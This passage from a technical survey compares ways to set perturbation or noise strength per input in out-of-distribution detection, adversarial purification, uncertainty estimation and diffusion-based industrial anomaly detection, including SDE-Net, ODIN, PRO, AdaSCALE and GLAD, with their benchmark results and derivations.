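L is the ordinary prediction loss at the final state x_T. g should give low noise on familiar data and high noise on everything else. Using real unfamiliar data would require a careful choice of dataset, so Kong and colleagues make pseudo-OOD data by adding Gaussian noise of variance 4 to the training data. In their regression experiments, where each feature has a variance of 1, this noise has twice the standard deviation of the data. The objective doesn't stop g from growing without limit on these noisy copies, so they pass its output through a sigmoid, which keeps it between 0 and 1, and multiply the result by a cap, σ_max.

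At test time they run the network 10 times on each input. The variance of the final state measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data. The average entropy of the predictions measures aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data and remains however much one collects. To detect unfamiliar images, they gave every method the same score, the probability of the predicted class. These are the FPR95 values, in per cent:

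| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Plain classifier | Ensemble of five | SDE-Net without pseudo-OOD data | SDE-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SEMEION (other handwritten digits) | 6.0 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| MNIST | SVHN | 9.9 | 7.3 | 9.7 | 2.2 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 33.9 | 33.5 | 31.8 | 12.5 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 34.8 | 16.6 |

Without the pseudo-OOD data, SDE-Net does about as well as a plain classifier, so nearly all of the gain comes from training g to tell the two kinds of data apart rather than from the noise in the network. The choice of pseudo-OOD data mattered little on MNIST. Kong and colleagues replaced the noisy digits with images of pure noise, then with SVHN photographs, and FPR95 stayed at or below 2.2% on three unfamiliar datasets. MNIST is an easy case, though, and they did not repeat this test on SVHN.

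Accuracy on clean inputs fell slightly, from 95.2% to 94.2% on SVHN and from 99.5% to 99.4% on MNIST. SDE-Net has only about half as many parameters as the plain classifier, so the noise may not have caused the whole drop.

For regression, Kong and colleagues trained models to predict a song's release year from its audio features, and used Boston housing data as the unfamiliar inputs. These inputs were rather artificial, because the housing features had to be repeated six times and the remaining entries filled with zeros to match the number of audio features. SDE-Net reached an AUROC of 84.4%, against 59.8% for the best competing method.

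Learning the rule did not remove every hand-set constant. For stability, Kong and colleagues trained with a σ_max of 20 on MNIST and 5 on SVHN, then used 500 on both at test time. On SVHN, this multiplied every strength by 100. In effect, people still chose the scale of the perturbations after g had learned how to rank the inputs.

The learned rule also has trouble with changes unlike those in its training. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard attack that improves its perturbation over many small steps. After 100 steps, SDE-Net still detected attacked MNIST digits with an AUROC above 80%, but on SVHN it quickly became overconfident, as did every other method except the ensemble. Kong and colleagues suspect that SVHN's higher dimensionality is the cause. Another possible reason is that g learned from copies with very heavy noise, so its training never required it to react to a perturbation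 of a few brightness levels.

### Learning a strength for each weight

Singh and Mishra (2021), in *Probabilistic Trust Intervals for Out of Distribution Detection*, perturb the weights of a finished classifier instead of its inputs. They keep the original weights μ and add Gaussian noise to each, with a separate standard deviation σ for every weight. Each draw of the noise gives a slightly different copy of the network. If the copies agree about an input, it is probably familiar. Only the σ's need training, on familiar data alone, and the loss is

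average of −log P(D | μ + σ · noise) + π₁ · s² − π₂ · log σ.

The first term keeps the copies accurate on the training data D. The second penalises disagreement between copies, measured by s², the variance of the class probabilities between copies, summed over the classes. Zero noise would remove all disagreement and make the detector useless. The third term prevents this by rewarding larger σ's, and the constants π₁ and π₂ set the balance.

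Their evidence for learning the strengths comes from a small MNIST classifier. Adding noise from N(0, 1) to its weights cut accuracy from about 98% to about 10%, no better than guessing among ten digits. Weaker noise, from N(0, 0.01), gave an FPR95 of about 55% on FashionMNIST, twice the 27.5% they measured for the unperturbed network's softmax score. The learned strengths lowered the FPR95 to 12.5% and barely changed accuracy, which went from 98.53% to 98.49%.

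Singh and Mishra conclude that setting the strengths by hand is "nearly impossible". Their evidence for this is weak, because they report results for only two values and nothing in between. But setting the strengths by hand is still hard, because a network has many weights and some tolerate much more noise than others.

The gains were smaller elsewhere. For three networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 71.4% to 67.4%, from 70.7% to 64.4% and from 70.2% to 68.7%. An SVHN network lost 1.5 points of accuracy. Training took little compute. The deepest network, with 100 layers, needed 120 batches of 64 images, about 15% of the CIFAR-10 training set. VGG-16, an older design, needed 1,712 batches, just over two passes through the set.

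The method learns the σ's but uses the same ones for every input, so familiar and unfamiliar inputs get the same noise. They differ only in how much that noise changes the output.

### Learning the shape of the noise

In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapt the noise to each input but keep its strength fixed. Their method protects systems that check whether two recordings come from the same speaker. They measure the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. An attack raised one system's EER from 1.25% to 69.35%. AudioPure, which does for sound what DiffPure does for images, lowered it to 3.85%. With AudioPure's noise but not its denoising, the EER was 4.05%, so the noise accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

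They therefore trained a network to produce better noise. For a recording x, it computes

noise(x) = λ · u(x) + √(1 − λ²) · random Gaussian noise,

where u(x) is the network's output after rescaling to a fixed length. A fixed diffusion step then determines how much of this goes into the recording. With λ at 0.7, the learned and random parts have nearly equal weights. During training, the verification system stays frozen. The predictor learns from pairs of clean and attacked recordings, and the loss asks the system to recognise the original speaker in both after purification.

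The main benefit was a smaller loss of accuracy on unattacked recordings, where the EER was 1.75%, against 2.90% with AudioPure. Robustness was about the same, with both averaging 3.58% over three lengths of one attack, and the predictor ran more than three times as fast. It also worked on three other verification systems without further training.

The advantage shrank when the attacker knew about the purifier and computed gradients through it. The predictor's EER rose to 11.15% with its first noise step, slightly worse than AudioPure's 10.40%, but was 9.35% with its second. A simpler variant, which adds the learned noise without a diffusion schedule, reached an EER of 53.30%, so attackers can apparently exploit learned noise.

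Bai and colleagues also replaced the fixed step with a per-input step, as SSNI does, and found no consistent gain. With the predictor, the EER fell from 4.45% to 4.30% after 50 attack iterations but rose from 3.65% to 3.80% after 200. With AudioPure, the per-input step was slightly worse than the fixed step on average, and processing took about 20 times as long. There may have been little room for improvement, since AudioPure's EER under the 50-iteration attack was 3.85% at step 1, 5.10% at step 2 and 6.85% at step 3. The smallest available step was therefore probably already right for most recordings. It makes sense to check whether the best strength varies much between inputs before building a per-input rule.

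### Infer-noise: perturbing a trained network as it is

Mi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression*, estimate uncertainty without training anything. Dense regression means predicting a number for every pixel, such as its distance from the camera. Their method, infer-noise, adds Gaussian noise to the output of one layer of a trained network and runs the rest of the network several times, with fresh noise each time. The variance of the results at each pixel is the uncertainty estimate. The user keeps the unperturbed prediction, so accuracy doesn't change, but the extra runs take computing time.

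They tried six noise strengths (σ from 0.01 to 0.5), one layer at a time. Each run used the same σ for every image, but the variance still differs between images because the network is more sensitive to noise on some than on others.

A theorem connects this sensitivity to the prediction error. Let s be the standard deviation of the noisy outputs and e the error of the original output. Mi and colleagues assume that the original output behaves like one more draw from the noisy ones. They also assume that the average noisy output misses the truth by a random amount with standard deviation B, and that this randomness is independent of s. Then

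corr(s, e) = √( (2/π)(1 − λ²) / (1 − (2/π)λ²) ) · corr(s, s_B),

with s_B = √(s² + B²) and λ² = (average of s_B)² / (average of s_B²). The correlation is never negative, and for single pixels it cannot exceed √(2/π), or about 0.8. It falls to zero if s is the same everywhere, and also as B becomes very large.

The noise has to be what they call tolerable because strong noise pushes the average output away from the truth, which raises B and weakens the link between sensitivity and error. In their experiments, perturbations worked well as long as they worsened the network's performance by less than 20%.

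The next table gives the correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual error, for whole images and for single pixels. Two of the networks enlarge photographs (super-resolution) and one estimates depth. The comparison methods all need training: dropout switches off random parts of the network during both training and use, the ensemble consists of eight networks, and the last method trains a network to output its own uncertainty.

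| Network | Level | Infer-noise | Dropout | Ensemble | Trained to output uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRGAN (super-resolution) | image | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| | pixel | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| SRresnet (super-resolution) | image | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| | pixel | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| FCRN (depth) | image | 0.71 | 0.47 | not tested | not tested |
| | pixel | 0.29 | 0.13 | not tested | not tested |

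Infer-noise did best on depth and was nearly useless for ranking whole images with SRresnet, though the image-level figures for super-resolution are rough because the test set has only 14 images. The depth result overstates the method's advantage, because the depth network had dropout only near its end. An earlier version of the paper, *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression* (2019), says that retraining with dropout in the middle layers should give results comparable to those of infer-dropout, a related method that scored about the same as infer-noise on depth. It also says that every method ran with its best settings. Choosing the best σ requires knowing the true errors, which a user with unlabelled images would not have.

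Nobody seems to have combined infer-noise with a per-input σ. For small noise, the output variance grows in proportion to σ², so doubling σ for an atypical image would quadruple its uncertainty. That uncertainty would reflect both typicality and sensitivity, much as SDE-Net's does by design. A user who wanted only the sensitivity would have to divide the variance by σ².

### What calibration has to supply

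A learned rule fits its task closely. Learning let SDE-Net distinguish sharply between familiar and unfamiliar data, and it let Singh and Mishra set far more strengths than anyone could tune by hand. Dual randomized smoothing, a certification method, also learns its rule by training a network to choose σ for each input. But learning a rule requires access to training data and to the inside of a model, and the rule depends on the examples its designers picked. Bai and colleagues needed attacked recordings, and Kong and colleagues needed data to stand in for everything unfamiliar.

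A training-free rule has to get the same information from calibration. The operator needs a reference set and a scale that converts deviation from normal into perturbation strength. SSNI takes its scale from the best fixed level. A maximum strength is also useful, and Mi and colleagues' 20% limit suggests finding it by raising the strength on labelled familiar inputs until performance has dropped by as much as the operator will accept.

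None of these steps requires unfamiliar inputs, though someone may have used attacked images to find SSNI's fixed level. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) changes the search for ODIN's step size so that it no longer uses unfamiliar data.

Clean data, however, can only show how much perturbation familiar inputs tolerate. Determining how much an attacked image or a broken part needs takes examples of those attacks or defects, or a guess. Designers of learned rules face the same problem when they choose what to train on. Their choice ends up in the weights, so correcting it means training again, whereas the operator of a training-free rule can change a constant.

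## Flagging unfamiliar inputs with gradient-based perturbation

ODIN is well suited to testing a different perturbation strength for each input, because its perturbation has only one constant, the step size ε. But much of ODIN's success comes from the temperature rather than the perturbation.

### How ODIN computes its score

ODIN starts by dividing the network's logits by the temperature T before it turns them into probabilities:

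S_i(x) = exp(f_i(x)/T) / (sum over all classes j of exp(f_j(x)/T)).

The softmax score S(x) is the largest of these values. Classifiers normally use T = 1, but Liang and colleagues settled on T = 1,000 in most of their tests. At that temperature, every probability is close to 1/N for N classes, but the small remaining differences rank the images better.

An example with invented logits shows why. Suppose a familiar photograph of a dog gets 10 for dog, 9 for cat and 0 for each of the eight other classes. An unfamiliar picture gets 10 for its top class and 6 for each of the nine others. At T = 1, the dog photograph scores 0.73 and the unfamiliar picture 0.86, because the cat logit is so close to the dog logit. At T = 1,000, the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the rest, which is 9 for the dog photograph and 4 for the unfamiliar picture, so the dog photograph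 scores higher.

ODIN then computes the gradient of the log-score with respect to the pixels and takes one step:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x)).

Finally, ODIN runs x̃ through the network and flags the image as unfamiliar if S(x̃) is at or below a threshold. The whole procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

The effect of the step follows from a first-order expansion. Let g be the gradient of the log-score. A small change d to the pixels raises the log-score by about g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …, and here each d_i is ε · sign(g_i). Since g_i · sign(g_i) = |g_i|,

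log S(x̃) ≈ log S(x) + ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + …) = log S(x) + ε · ‖g‖₁.

To first order, no other change of at most ε per pixel raises the score more. The first-order approximation becomes inaccurate for large steps, and Liang and colleagues found that detection got worse at those step sizes.

Liang and colleagues found that familiar images have larger gradients than unfamiliar ones even when their softmax scores were the same before the step, which is why the larger gradients help. If the gradient norm depended only on the score and rose with it, the step would leave the images in the same order and the detector would be no better than before.

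The temperature affects the gradient too. Differentiating the log-score gives

g = (1/T) · (sum over the other classes j of S_j · (∇f_top − ∇f_j)).

At T = 1, an image with a score of 0.999 has only 0.001 of probability spread over the other classes, so its gradient nearly vanishes. Its log-score also can't rise by more than about 0.001, because a probability can't exceed 1. At T = 1,000, all the S_j are close to 1/N, and even images the model classifies very confidently keep a useful gradient. The factor 1/T shrinks the differences between scores and the gains from perturbation equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

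### Tuning the step on unfamiliar images

For each unfamiliar dataset, Liang and colleagues tried 21 values of ε and ten temperatures and kept the pair with the lowest FPR95. For a DenseNet (a network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier ones) trained on CIFAR-10, the best ε was 0.0014 for six of the seven unfamiliar sets. For the seventh, a set of patches cropped from the LSUN collection of scene photographs, the best ε was 0.

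They also tuned on one dataset and tested on the others. Because tuning on the LSUN patches gave ε = 0, those results show roughly what the temperature achieves on its own. These are the FPR95 values, in per cent, for the photographic datasets:

| Unfamiliar images | Softmax score at T = 1 | T = 1,000, no step | T = 1,000, ε = 0.0014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
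| TinyImageNet, resized | 40.7 | 14.9 | 7.5 |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3 | 8.1 | 13.8 |
| LSUN, resized | 33.6 | 10.4 | 4.8 |
| iSUN (scenes), resized | 37.2 | 12.6 | 6.3 |

Most of the reduction in errors comes from the temperature. The perturbation step then removes about half of the remaining errors on the resized sets, but adds errors on the LSUN patches. An operator who tuned on those patches would skip the step and let through about twice as many resized images. The claim that the choice of tuning data hardly matters therefore holds for most of these sets, but not all.

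The best ε also varies with the classifier. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, it was between 0.0018 and 0.0038. For a Wide ResNet trained on 80 of the 100 classes, it was 0.0002 or 0.0004 on the photographic sets. No setting helped much when the unfamiliar images came from the 20 classes left out of training. The DenseNet's FPR95 fell from 84.1% to 81.1%, with ε at 0.0002.

ODIN has since done badly on OpenOOD, a benchmark that runs many detectors on the same networks and datasets. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) report in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* that ODIN's average FPR95 on a CIFAR-10 network was 63.8%, compared with 37.2% for the plain softmax score. Their explanation is that the perturbation step makes the network more confident about unfamiliar images that resemble the training data, but has little effect on familiar images because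 the network is already very confident about them.

### What a per-input step would change

As an invented example, suppose two images both have a softmax score of 0.80 before the perturbation, but the gradient norm is 50 for the familiar image and 20 for the unfamiliar one. A perturbation with ε = 0.0014 raises their log-scores by 0.070 and 0.028, so the scores rise to about 0.86 and 0.82 and the log-scores now differ by 0.042.

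A typicality estimate could instead set ε, halving the step for any input that looks unfamiliar. If the estimate is right about both images, the unfamiliar one gains only 0.014 and the gap widens to 0.056. If it misjudges only the familiar image, that image gains 0.035 instead of 0.070, and the gap is 0.021, half of what the fixed step gave. If it misjudges both, the gap is 0.007.

How accurate the estimate has to be follows from these numbers. If the rule halves the step for a share q of familiar inputs and a share p of unfamiliar ones, the average gap is

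0.042 − 0.035q + 0.014p.

This exceeds 0.042 only if p is more than 2.5 times q, where 2.5 is the ratio of the two gradient norms. A rule that wrongly halves the step for 5% of familiar inputs must therefore identify more than 12.5% of unfamiliar ones to be an improvement, and a rule that wrongly halves it for 20% must identify more than half. The better ODIN's fixed step works, the more the rule loses with each familiar input it gets wrong.

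The average also doesn't show which images the mistakes fall on. FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring familiar images, since the threshold must let 95% of familiar images pass. An unusual photograph of a dog may already have a low softmax score, and the typicality estimate is likely to be wrong on the same photograph. Halving its step then penalizes it a second time for being unusual. The threshold has to drop to keep such images, which lets more unfamiliar ones pass. Both errors are more likely to occur on the same image if the typicality estimate comes from the classifier itself.

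An operator with a good typicality estimate could also keep ε fixed and add the weighted estimate to the final log-score. This uses the same information without multiplying it by the gradient norm, so it is the baseline a per-input ε would have to beat.

The nearest published methods adapt something other than ε. In *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection*, Regmi (2024) proposes invariant-ODIN (i-ODIN), a variant that selects pixels. It builds on a mask that keeps the largest entries of the gradient and sets the rest to zero. The large entries tend to fall on the object and the small ones on its background. Restricting ODIN's step to the pixels the mask keeps would give a gain of ε times the sum of |g_i| over those pixels. A familiar background whose pixels all have small gradients could then no longer add to an unfamiliar picture's gain.

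ODIN has serious trouble with unfamiliar images that have familiar backgrounds. Regmi tested it on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which water birds mostly appear over water and land birds over land. The unfamiliar images had the same kinds of background. ODIN's AUROC was 84.9%, against 77.2% for the softmax score, but its FPR95 was 100%, against 60.4%, so at that threshold it flagged none of the unfamiliar images. A mask might help, but someone still has to choose ε and the share of pixels to keep.

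### PRO: stepping towards lower confidence

Chen and colleagues reverse the direction of ODIN's step. Their method, PRO (short for perturbation-rectified OOD detection), lowers the score of every input, on the assumption that the scores of unfamiliar inputs fall further. Starting from the original image x₀, it repeats

x_{t+1} = x_t − ε · sign(∇g(x_t))

for K steps, where g now stands for the score itself. It records the score at every step and returns the lowest. Returning the last score would be risky because a step against the gradient can overshoot and raise the score, and with large steps this happened to many unfamiliar images.

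PRO uses the same step size and maximum number of steps for every image. But the lowest score may come after one step for one image and after five for another, so the amount of perturbation used for the final score varies between images. PRO finds this amount by searching for the classifier's lowest score, without estimating how typical the image is.

PRO's premise seems to conflict with ODIN's. To first order, a downward step lowers the log-score by the same ε · ‖g‖₁ that an upward step adds, so if familiar images have larger gradients, PRO should lower their log-scores more. Temperature explains part of the conflict, because at T = 1 very confidently classified images have tiny gradients, and familiar images are more often classified confidently. But it can't explain all of it, because PRO also worked on CIFAR-10 with T = 1,000, where its average FPR95 was 31.9%. Familiar images may not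 have larger gradients in all classifiers. Liang and colleagues measured the gradients on DenseNets and Wide ResNets, while the OpenOOD network on which ODIN did so badly is a ResNet-18.

The table gives FPR95 in per cent. "Near" datasets resemble the training data and "far" ones differ more obviously. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over two near and four far datasets.

| Network | Softmax score | PRO on the softmax score | ODIN |
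|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 37.2 | 31.4 | 63.8 |
| CIFAR-10, trained for robustness | 32.9 | 26.4 | 68.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble trained for robustness | 21.4 | 23.1 | 22.8 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 54.8 | 56.1 | 57.9 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 58.7 | 58.5 | 58.9 |
| ImageNet, near | 65.7 | 65.0 | 72.5 |
| ImageNet, far | 51.5 | 52.9 | 44.0 |

PRO achieved its best result with GEN, a score related to entropy that uses many of the class probabilities. On the single robust CIFAR-10 network, adding PRO to GEN lowered the average FPR95 from 42.9% to 19.8%. The best detector without PRO, which measures the distance to the nearest training features, reached 30.0%. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, that detector did better, at 27.5% against 29.6% for PRO with GEN.

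On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet the gains mostly disappear. Chen and colleagues applied the same perturbation to networks with different numbers of classes and found that the scores of familiar images also fell more as the number of classes grew. PRO loses its advantage because it needs those scores to stay nearly unchanged. Networks trained for robustness help, but the method is no longer training-free if an operator has to replace the deployed network with one. PRO's constants also need tuning. The example settings for the softmax score are a step of 0.0003 repeated three times on CIFAR-10 and 0.001 repeated five times on CIFAR-100.

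### AdaSCALE: a fixed probe and an adaptive scale

Regmi (2026), in *AdaSCALE*, uses a perturbation to estimate how unfamiliar an input is, then adjusts a different part of the detector. The method builds on SCALE, which multiplies the network's last internal activations by a factor before computing the energy score, log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …), from the resulting logits z. A high value marks an input as familiar. The factor depends on

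r = (sum of all activations) / (sum of the activations above the p-th percentile).

SCALE uses the same percentile p for every image. AdaSCALE raises p for images that look familiar, which leaves fewer activations in the denominator and makes r larger. Suppose the top 10% of an image's activations hold 40% of the total and the top 40% hold 80% (again invented numbers). Then r is 2.5 at the 90th percentile and 1.25 at the 60th. The AdaSCALE-A version multiplies the activations by e^r, which is about 12.2 at the 90th percentile and 3.5 at the 60th.

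To choose p, AdaSCALE changes 5% of the image's colour values by ε = 0.5. It picks the values that matter least to the prediction, though random ones work about as well. It then runs the changed image through the network and measures

Q = sum of |a_j(changed) − a_j(original)| over the strongest 1% of activations a_j.

Strong activations shift more in unfamiliar images. A second term, C, adds up the strongest 5% of activations after the change. The combined estimate is Q′ = 10Q + C. C tends to be larger for familiar images, so it pulls against Q, and Regmi includes it to keep extreme values of Q from dominating the result. The last step compares Q′ with its values on clean reference images. If F is the share of reference images with a Q′ no larger than the input's,

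p = p_min + (1 − F) · (p_max − p_min).

For example, with limits of 60 and 90, an input with F = 0.10 gets the 87th percentile and one with F = 0.95 gets the 61.5th. For familiar inputs, F is spread evenly between 0 and 1 because it is their rank among inputs of the same kind. The rule must therefore give some of them nearly the weakest scaling, much like the familiar image that loses half its step in the ODIN example. The method helps only if unfamiliar inputs cluster near F = 1.

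Over eight networks trained on ImageNet, AdaSCALE-A had an average FPR95 of 61.2% on near datasets and 30.1% on far ones, compared with 71.9% and 38.3% for OptFS, the strongest earlier method on average. The improvements of 14.94% and 21.67% given in the abstract are relative, and amount to about 11 and 8 percentage points. SCALE is a better comparison for judging the adaptive rule, because it keeps the percentile fixed. On a ResNet-50, the network on which SCALE does best among earlier methods, FPR95 fell from 67.8% with SCALE to 59.0% with AdaSCALE-A on near datasets, and from 21.4% to 17.8% on far ones.

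The gains are smaller on CIFAR. On CIFAR-10's near datasets, AdaSCALE-A and the plain softmax score were nearly tied, at 43.1% and 43.2%. On CIFAR-100's near datasets, the softmax score was slightly better.

A typicality estimate that is a weak detector can apparently still be useful for setting a strength if it makes different mistakes from the score it adjusts. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet's near datasets, Q alone had an FPR95 of 79.8%, worse than SCALE's 67.8%, but using Q to set SCALE's percentile lowered SCALE's FPR95 to 59.4%. That result comes from only one network, however. Averaged over the eight networks, Q without the second term had an FPR95 of 42.6% on far datasets, worse than OptFS, and adding the term lowered it to 30.1%.

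The perturbation size, ε, is the same for every image. A larger step would usually shift the activations more, so if ε varied between images, their shifts would no longer be comparable. The fixed value still has to be chosen, and on the ResNet-50's near datasets, FPR95 was 63.8% at ε = 0.1, 59.0% at 0.5 and 61.6% at 1.0.

Regmi tuned ε and most of the other constants once, on the ResNet-50, and reused them everywhere, changing only the two percentile limits from case to case. The reference set can be very small. Ten clean images gave an FPR95 of 59.7% on the near datasets, compared with 59.0% for 5,000. The method takes about 2.9 times as long as SCALE, or 1.6 times if it changes random pixels.

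### When a reaction adds to the softmax score

Measuring a network's reaction to a perturbation takes extra passes, so it should provide information that the original output does not. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether it does, using six mild changes: a rotation by 2 degrees, small increases in brightness and contrast, weak noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is the average of two numbers, the share of changes that leave the predicted label unchanged and 1 minus the average shift in confidence.

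Most of their tests concern mistakes on familiar images rather than unfamiliar inputs. On clean data, the consistency score separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 81.9%, compared with 87.6% for the softmax score, averaged over 16 combinations of network and dataset. The consistency score also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

The reason lies in the margin, the gap between the two largest logits. If a perturbation shifts the list of logits by a vector of length D, it can close a gap of at most √2 · D, which happens when one logit falls and the other rises by the same amount. A label can therefore flip only if

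margin ≤ √2 · D.

The margin is already in the original output, so a label flip adds information only through D. For images with similar margins, D separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Most images whose labels flip have small margins, and the softmax score already ranks those images low.

Likewise, the classifier's reaction to a perturbation helps flag unfamiliar inputs only if it differs between familiar and unfamiliar images that have the same original logits. This condition applies to ODIN's gradient norm and to any typicality estimate computed from such reactions. Liang and colleagues came close to checking it when they compared images with equal softmax scores.

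Kalita and Singh also tested the scores on 14 CIFAR-10 networks with unfamiliar and attacked images. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for telling these apart from clean familiar images. The feature shift measures how far the six changes move the network's last internal features. Attack budgets are in brightness levels.

| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | PGD attack, budget 2 | PGD attack, budget 8 |
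|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 89.0 | 85.3 | 37.0 | 2.3 |
| Consistency, all six changes | 84.1 | 84.4 | 82.9 | 72.6 |
| Consistency, noise only | 91.0 | 84.6 | 58.3 | 6.1 |
| Feature shift | 76.8 | 81.1 | 91.4 | 88.8 |

The network's reactions to perturbation mostly detect unfamiliar photographs less well than the softmax score does, and Kalita and Singh had not predicted the small advantage of noise on SVHN. The feature shift resembles AdaSCALE's Q and, like Q, is a poor detector of unfamiliar images by itself. Attacks, however, make the network very confident in a wrong answer, so the softmax score ranks attacked images above clean ones, while the features still shift when the image changes.

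An attacker who knows about the consistency check can weaken it. With a budget of 4 brightness levels, the ordinary attack changed 98% of predictions, and the check detected it with an AUROC of 81%. When the attack also aimed for stable predictions, it still succeeded on 70% of images, and the AUROC dropped to 67%. Giving stability more weight pushed detection below chance, but then only 6% of the attacks changed the prediction.

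Consistency also helped on noisy photographs, where the networks were far too confident. Blur, which partly removes the noise, was the most useful single change. Alone, it separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 87.8%, against 75.3% for the margin. But when Kalita and Singh trained a model on clean images to combine consistency with confidence, the gain on noisy images was less than one point. A larger gain required labelled examples of similar noise.

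Kalita and Singh tested all six changes at five strengths and found that stronger changes made the consistency score worse at detecting errors by the CIFAR-10 networks. Its AUROC fell from 90.3% at the weakest setting to 75.5% at the strongest, compared with 92.0% for the softmax score. When they used a separate set of images to choose the strength, they selected the weakest setting in 40 of 42 runs.

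## Setting the noise level for anomaly detection by reconstruction

In reconstruction-based detection, the noise must disrupt the defect but leave enough of the normal areas to guide the restoration (*Single-Step Reconstruction-Free Anomaly Detection and Segmentation via Diffusion Models*, 2025). The right level depends on the defect. In an example from *GLAD*, 300 denoising steps are enough to remove a scratch, but restoring a missing component takes 900. At 900 steps, the restored component also ends up in a slightly different position, so comparing the reconstruction with the input marks normal areas as defective.

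### Noise, restore, compare

A recent detector of abnormal cells, in *Group Equivariant Diffusion for Anomaly Detection in Computational Cytology* (2026), follows the usual procedure with one step t* for every image. It noises an image x to that step, denoises it to get a reconstruction x̂, and computes

score(x) = average over all pixel values of (x − x̂)².

A fixed level is still common elsewhere too. *RDDPM* (2025) uses 250 of 1,000 steps for every image.

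Sakai, He and colleagues (2025), in *InvAD*, measured how much the fixed noise level matters on MVTec AD, a standard set of photographs of 15 kinds of objects and materials. They ran the diffusion model on features from a pretrained network instead of on pixels. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for telling images with defects from those without.

| Noise level, as a share of the full schedule | Schedule of 10 steps | Schedule of 1,000 steps |
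|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66.6 | 98.0 |
| 20% | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| 40% | 89.4 | 98.2 |
| 60% | 87.1 | 98.1 |
| 80% | 74.1 | 93.9 |

Sakai and colleagues conclude that the noise level is a burden to tune, which is true of the short schedule an operator would want for speed. With 1,000 steps, however, any level from 10% to 60% gives almost the same result, so a per-image rule can improve the average only slightly. An average over whole images can still hide large defects that the detector finds but outlines badly.

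### Choosing the level from nearest neighbours

Tebbe and Tayyub set the noise level before denoising starts, using each input's distance to the nearest training images. They pass every defect-free training image through a ResNet-34 feature network and keep the feature map from its second block. For each training image, they find the K = 20 images with the closest feature maps and average the 20 distances. They then divide the range of these averages into |B| = 10 bins of equal width.

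For a new image, the method computes the same average distance, finds the bin b that it falls into, and sets the level to

T̂ = ⌊(b/|B|) · T_max⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With T_max = 80, an image in bin 2 gets 16 steps and one in bin 9 gets 72. In their experiments they also rounded the result to the nearest 10 and used bin 2 as the minimum. Those two images therefore get 20 and 70 steps. Bins 2 and 3 both lead to 20, and bins 7 and 8 both lead to 60, so the rule has only seven different levels.

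The distance adds up differences over the whole feature map, so a missing component should raise it more than a scratch does. But the width of the bins depends on the most unusual training images. Suppose, for example, that the training averages run from 100 to 200, so each bin is 10 wide. A new image with an average of 185 falls into bin 9 and gets 72 steps. If one odd training image stretches the range to 300, the bins become 20 wide, and the same image falls into bin 5 and gets 40 steps. Tebbe and Tayyub welcome such outliers because they widen the range, and they expect defective images to lie much further out than defect-free ones. That may hold for a missing component, but a moderately damaged part could get too few steps.

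Their best version scales the compressed image, or latent, by √ᾱ_T̂ without adding noise. The β's in their schedule run from 0.0015 to 0.0195 over 1,000 steps. If they rise linearly, the factor is about 0.99 for 16 steps and 0.93 for 72, so denoising starts from nearly the original image. The number of denoising steps therefore determines the strength. At each step the denoiser treats the latent as noisy and moves it towards a normal item, so more steps allow a larger change. In some settings the method also pulls each step back towards the input, a technique from DDAD, the detector in *Anomaly Detection with Conditioned Denoising Diffusion Models* (2023).

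Choosing the noise level requires no training, but an operator with a new product would have to repeat most of the other training. Tebbe and Tayyub trained the diffusion model for 300 epochs (passes through the training set) and the feature network for up to three.

### Finding the step where the defect reappears

*GLAD* uses the diffusion model itself to judge how much noise an image needs. It first noises the image to a high step T, which is 750 for MVTec AD, and denoises it one step at a time. At each step t it compares this evolving reconstruction with a copy of the input noised directly to t. Both are noisy, so it first converts each one to an estimate of the clean image,

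clean estimate = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · predicted noise) / √ᾱ_t,

and then measures the difference between the two estimates with features from DINO, a pretrained image network.

At high noise levels the two estimates look alike, because the noise hides the defect in both. As t falls, the defect starts to show in the copy of the input but not in the reconstruction. The search stops when the difference between the two estimates exceeds a threshold δ. The method then noises the input to t + n, where n is a small safety margin, and denoises it from there. In one example, a damaged hazelnut reached a difference of 0.52 at step 661, just above its threshold of 0.50.

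If the difference stays small, the search ends at a minimum step, which is 350 for MVTec AD, so even an image without defects gets heavy noise. On the standard linear schedule, step 350 would leave about 53% of a defect's amplitude, and step 750 would leave about 6%.

The full method also treats parts of an image differently. It builds a mask from the differences and uses it to combine the two clean estimates, taking the reconstruction where the mask marks a likely defect and the input everywhere else. This preserves more detail in the defect-free areas.

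The threshold has a large effect on some products. Raising it improved results on transistors, which have cluttered backgrounds that heavy noise would alter. On metal tubes, raising it let faint defects survive, and performance dropped sharply. Each of the 15 MVTec AD classes has its own δ, from 0.32 to 0.50, chosen by trial and error. This tuning needs labelled defects, which a factory may not have. The denoiser also needs training on synthetic defects, so this method isn't training-free either.

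### Adaptive levels against fixed ones

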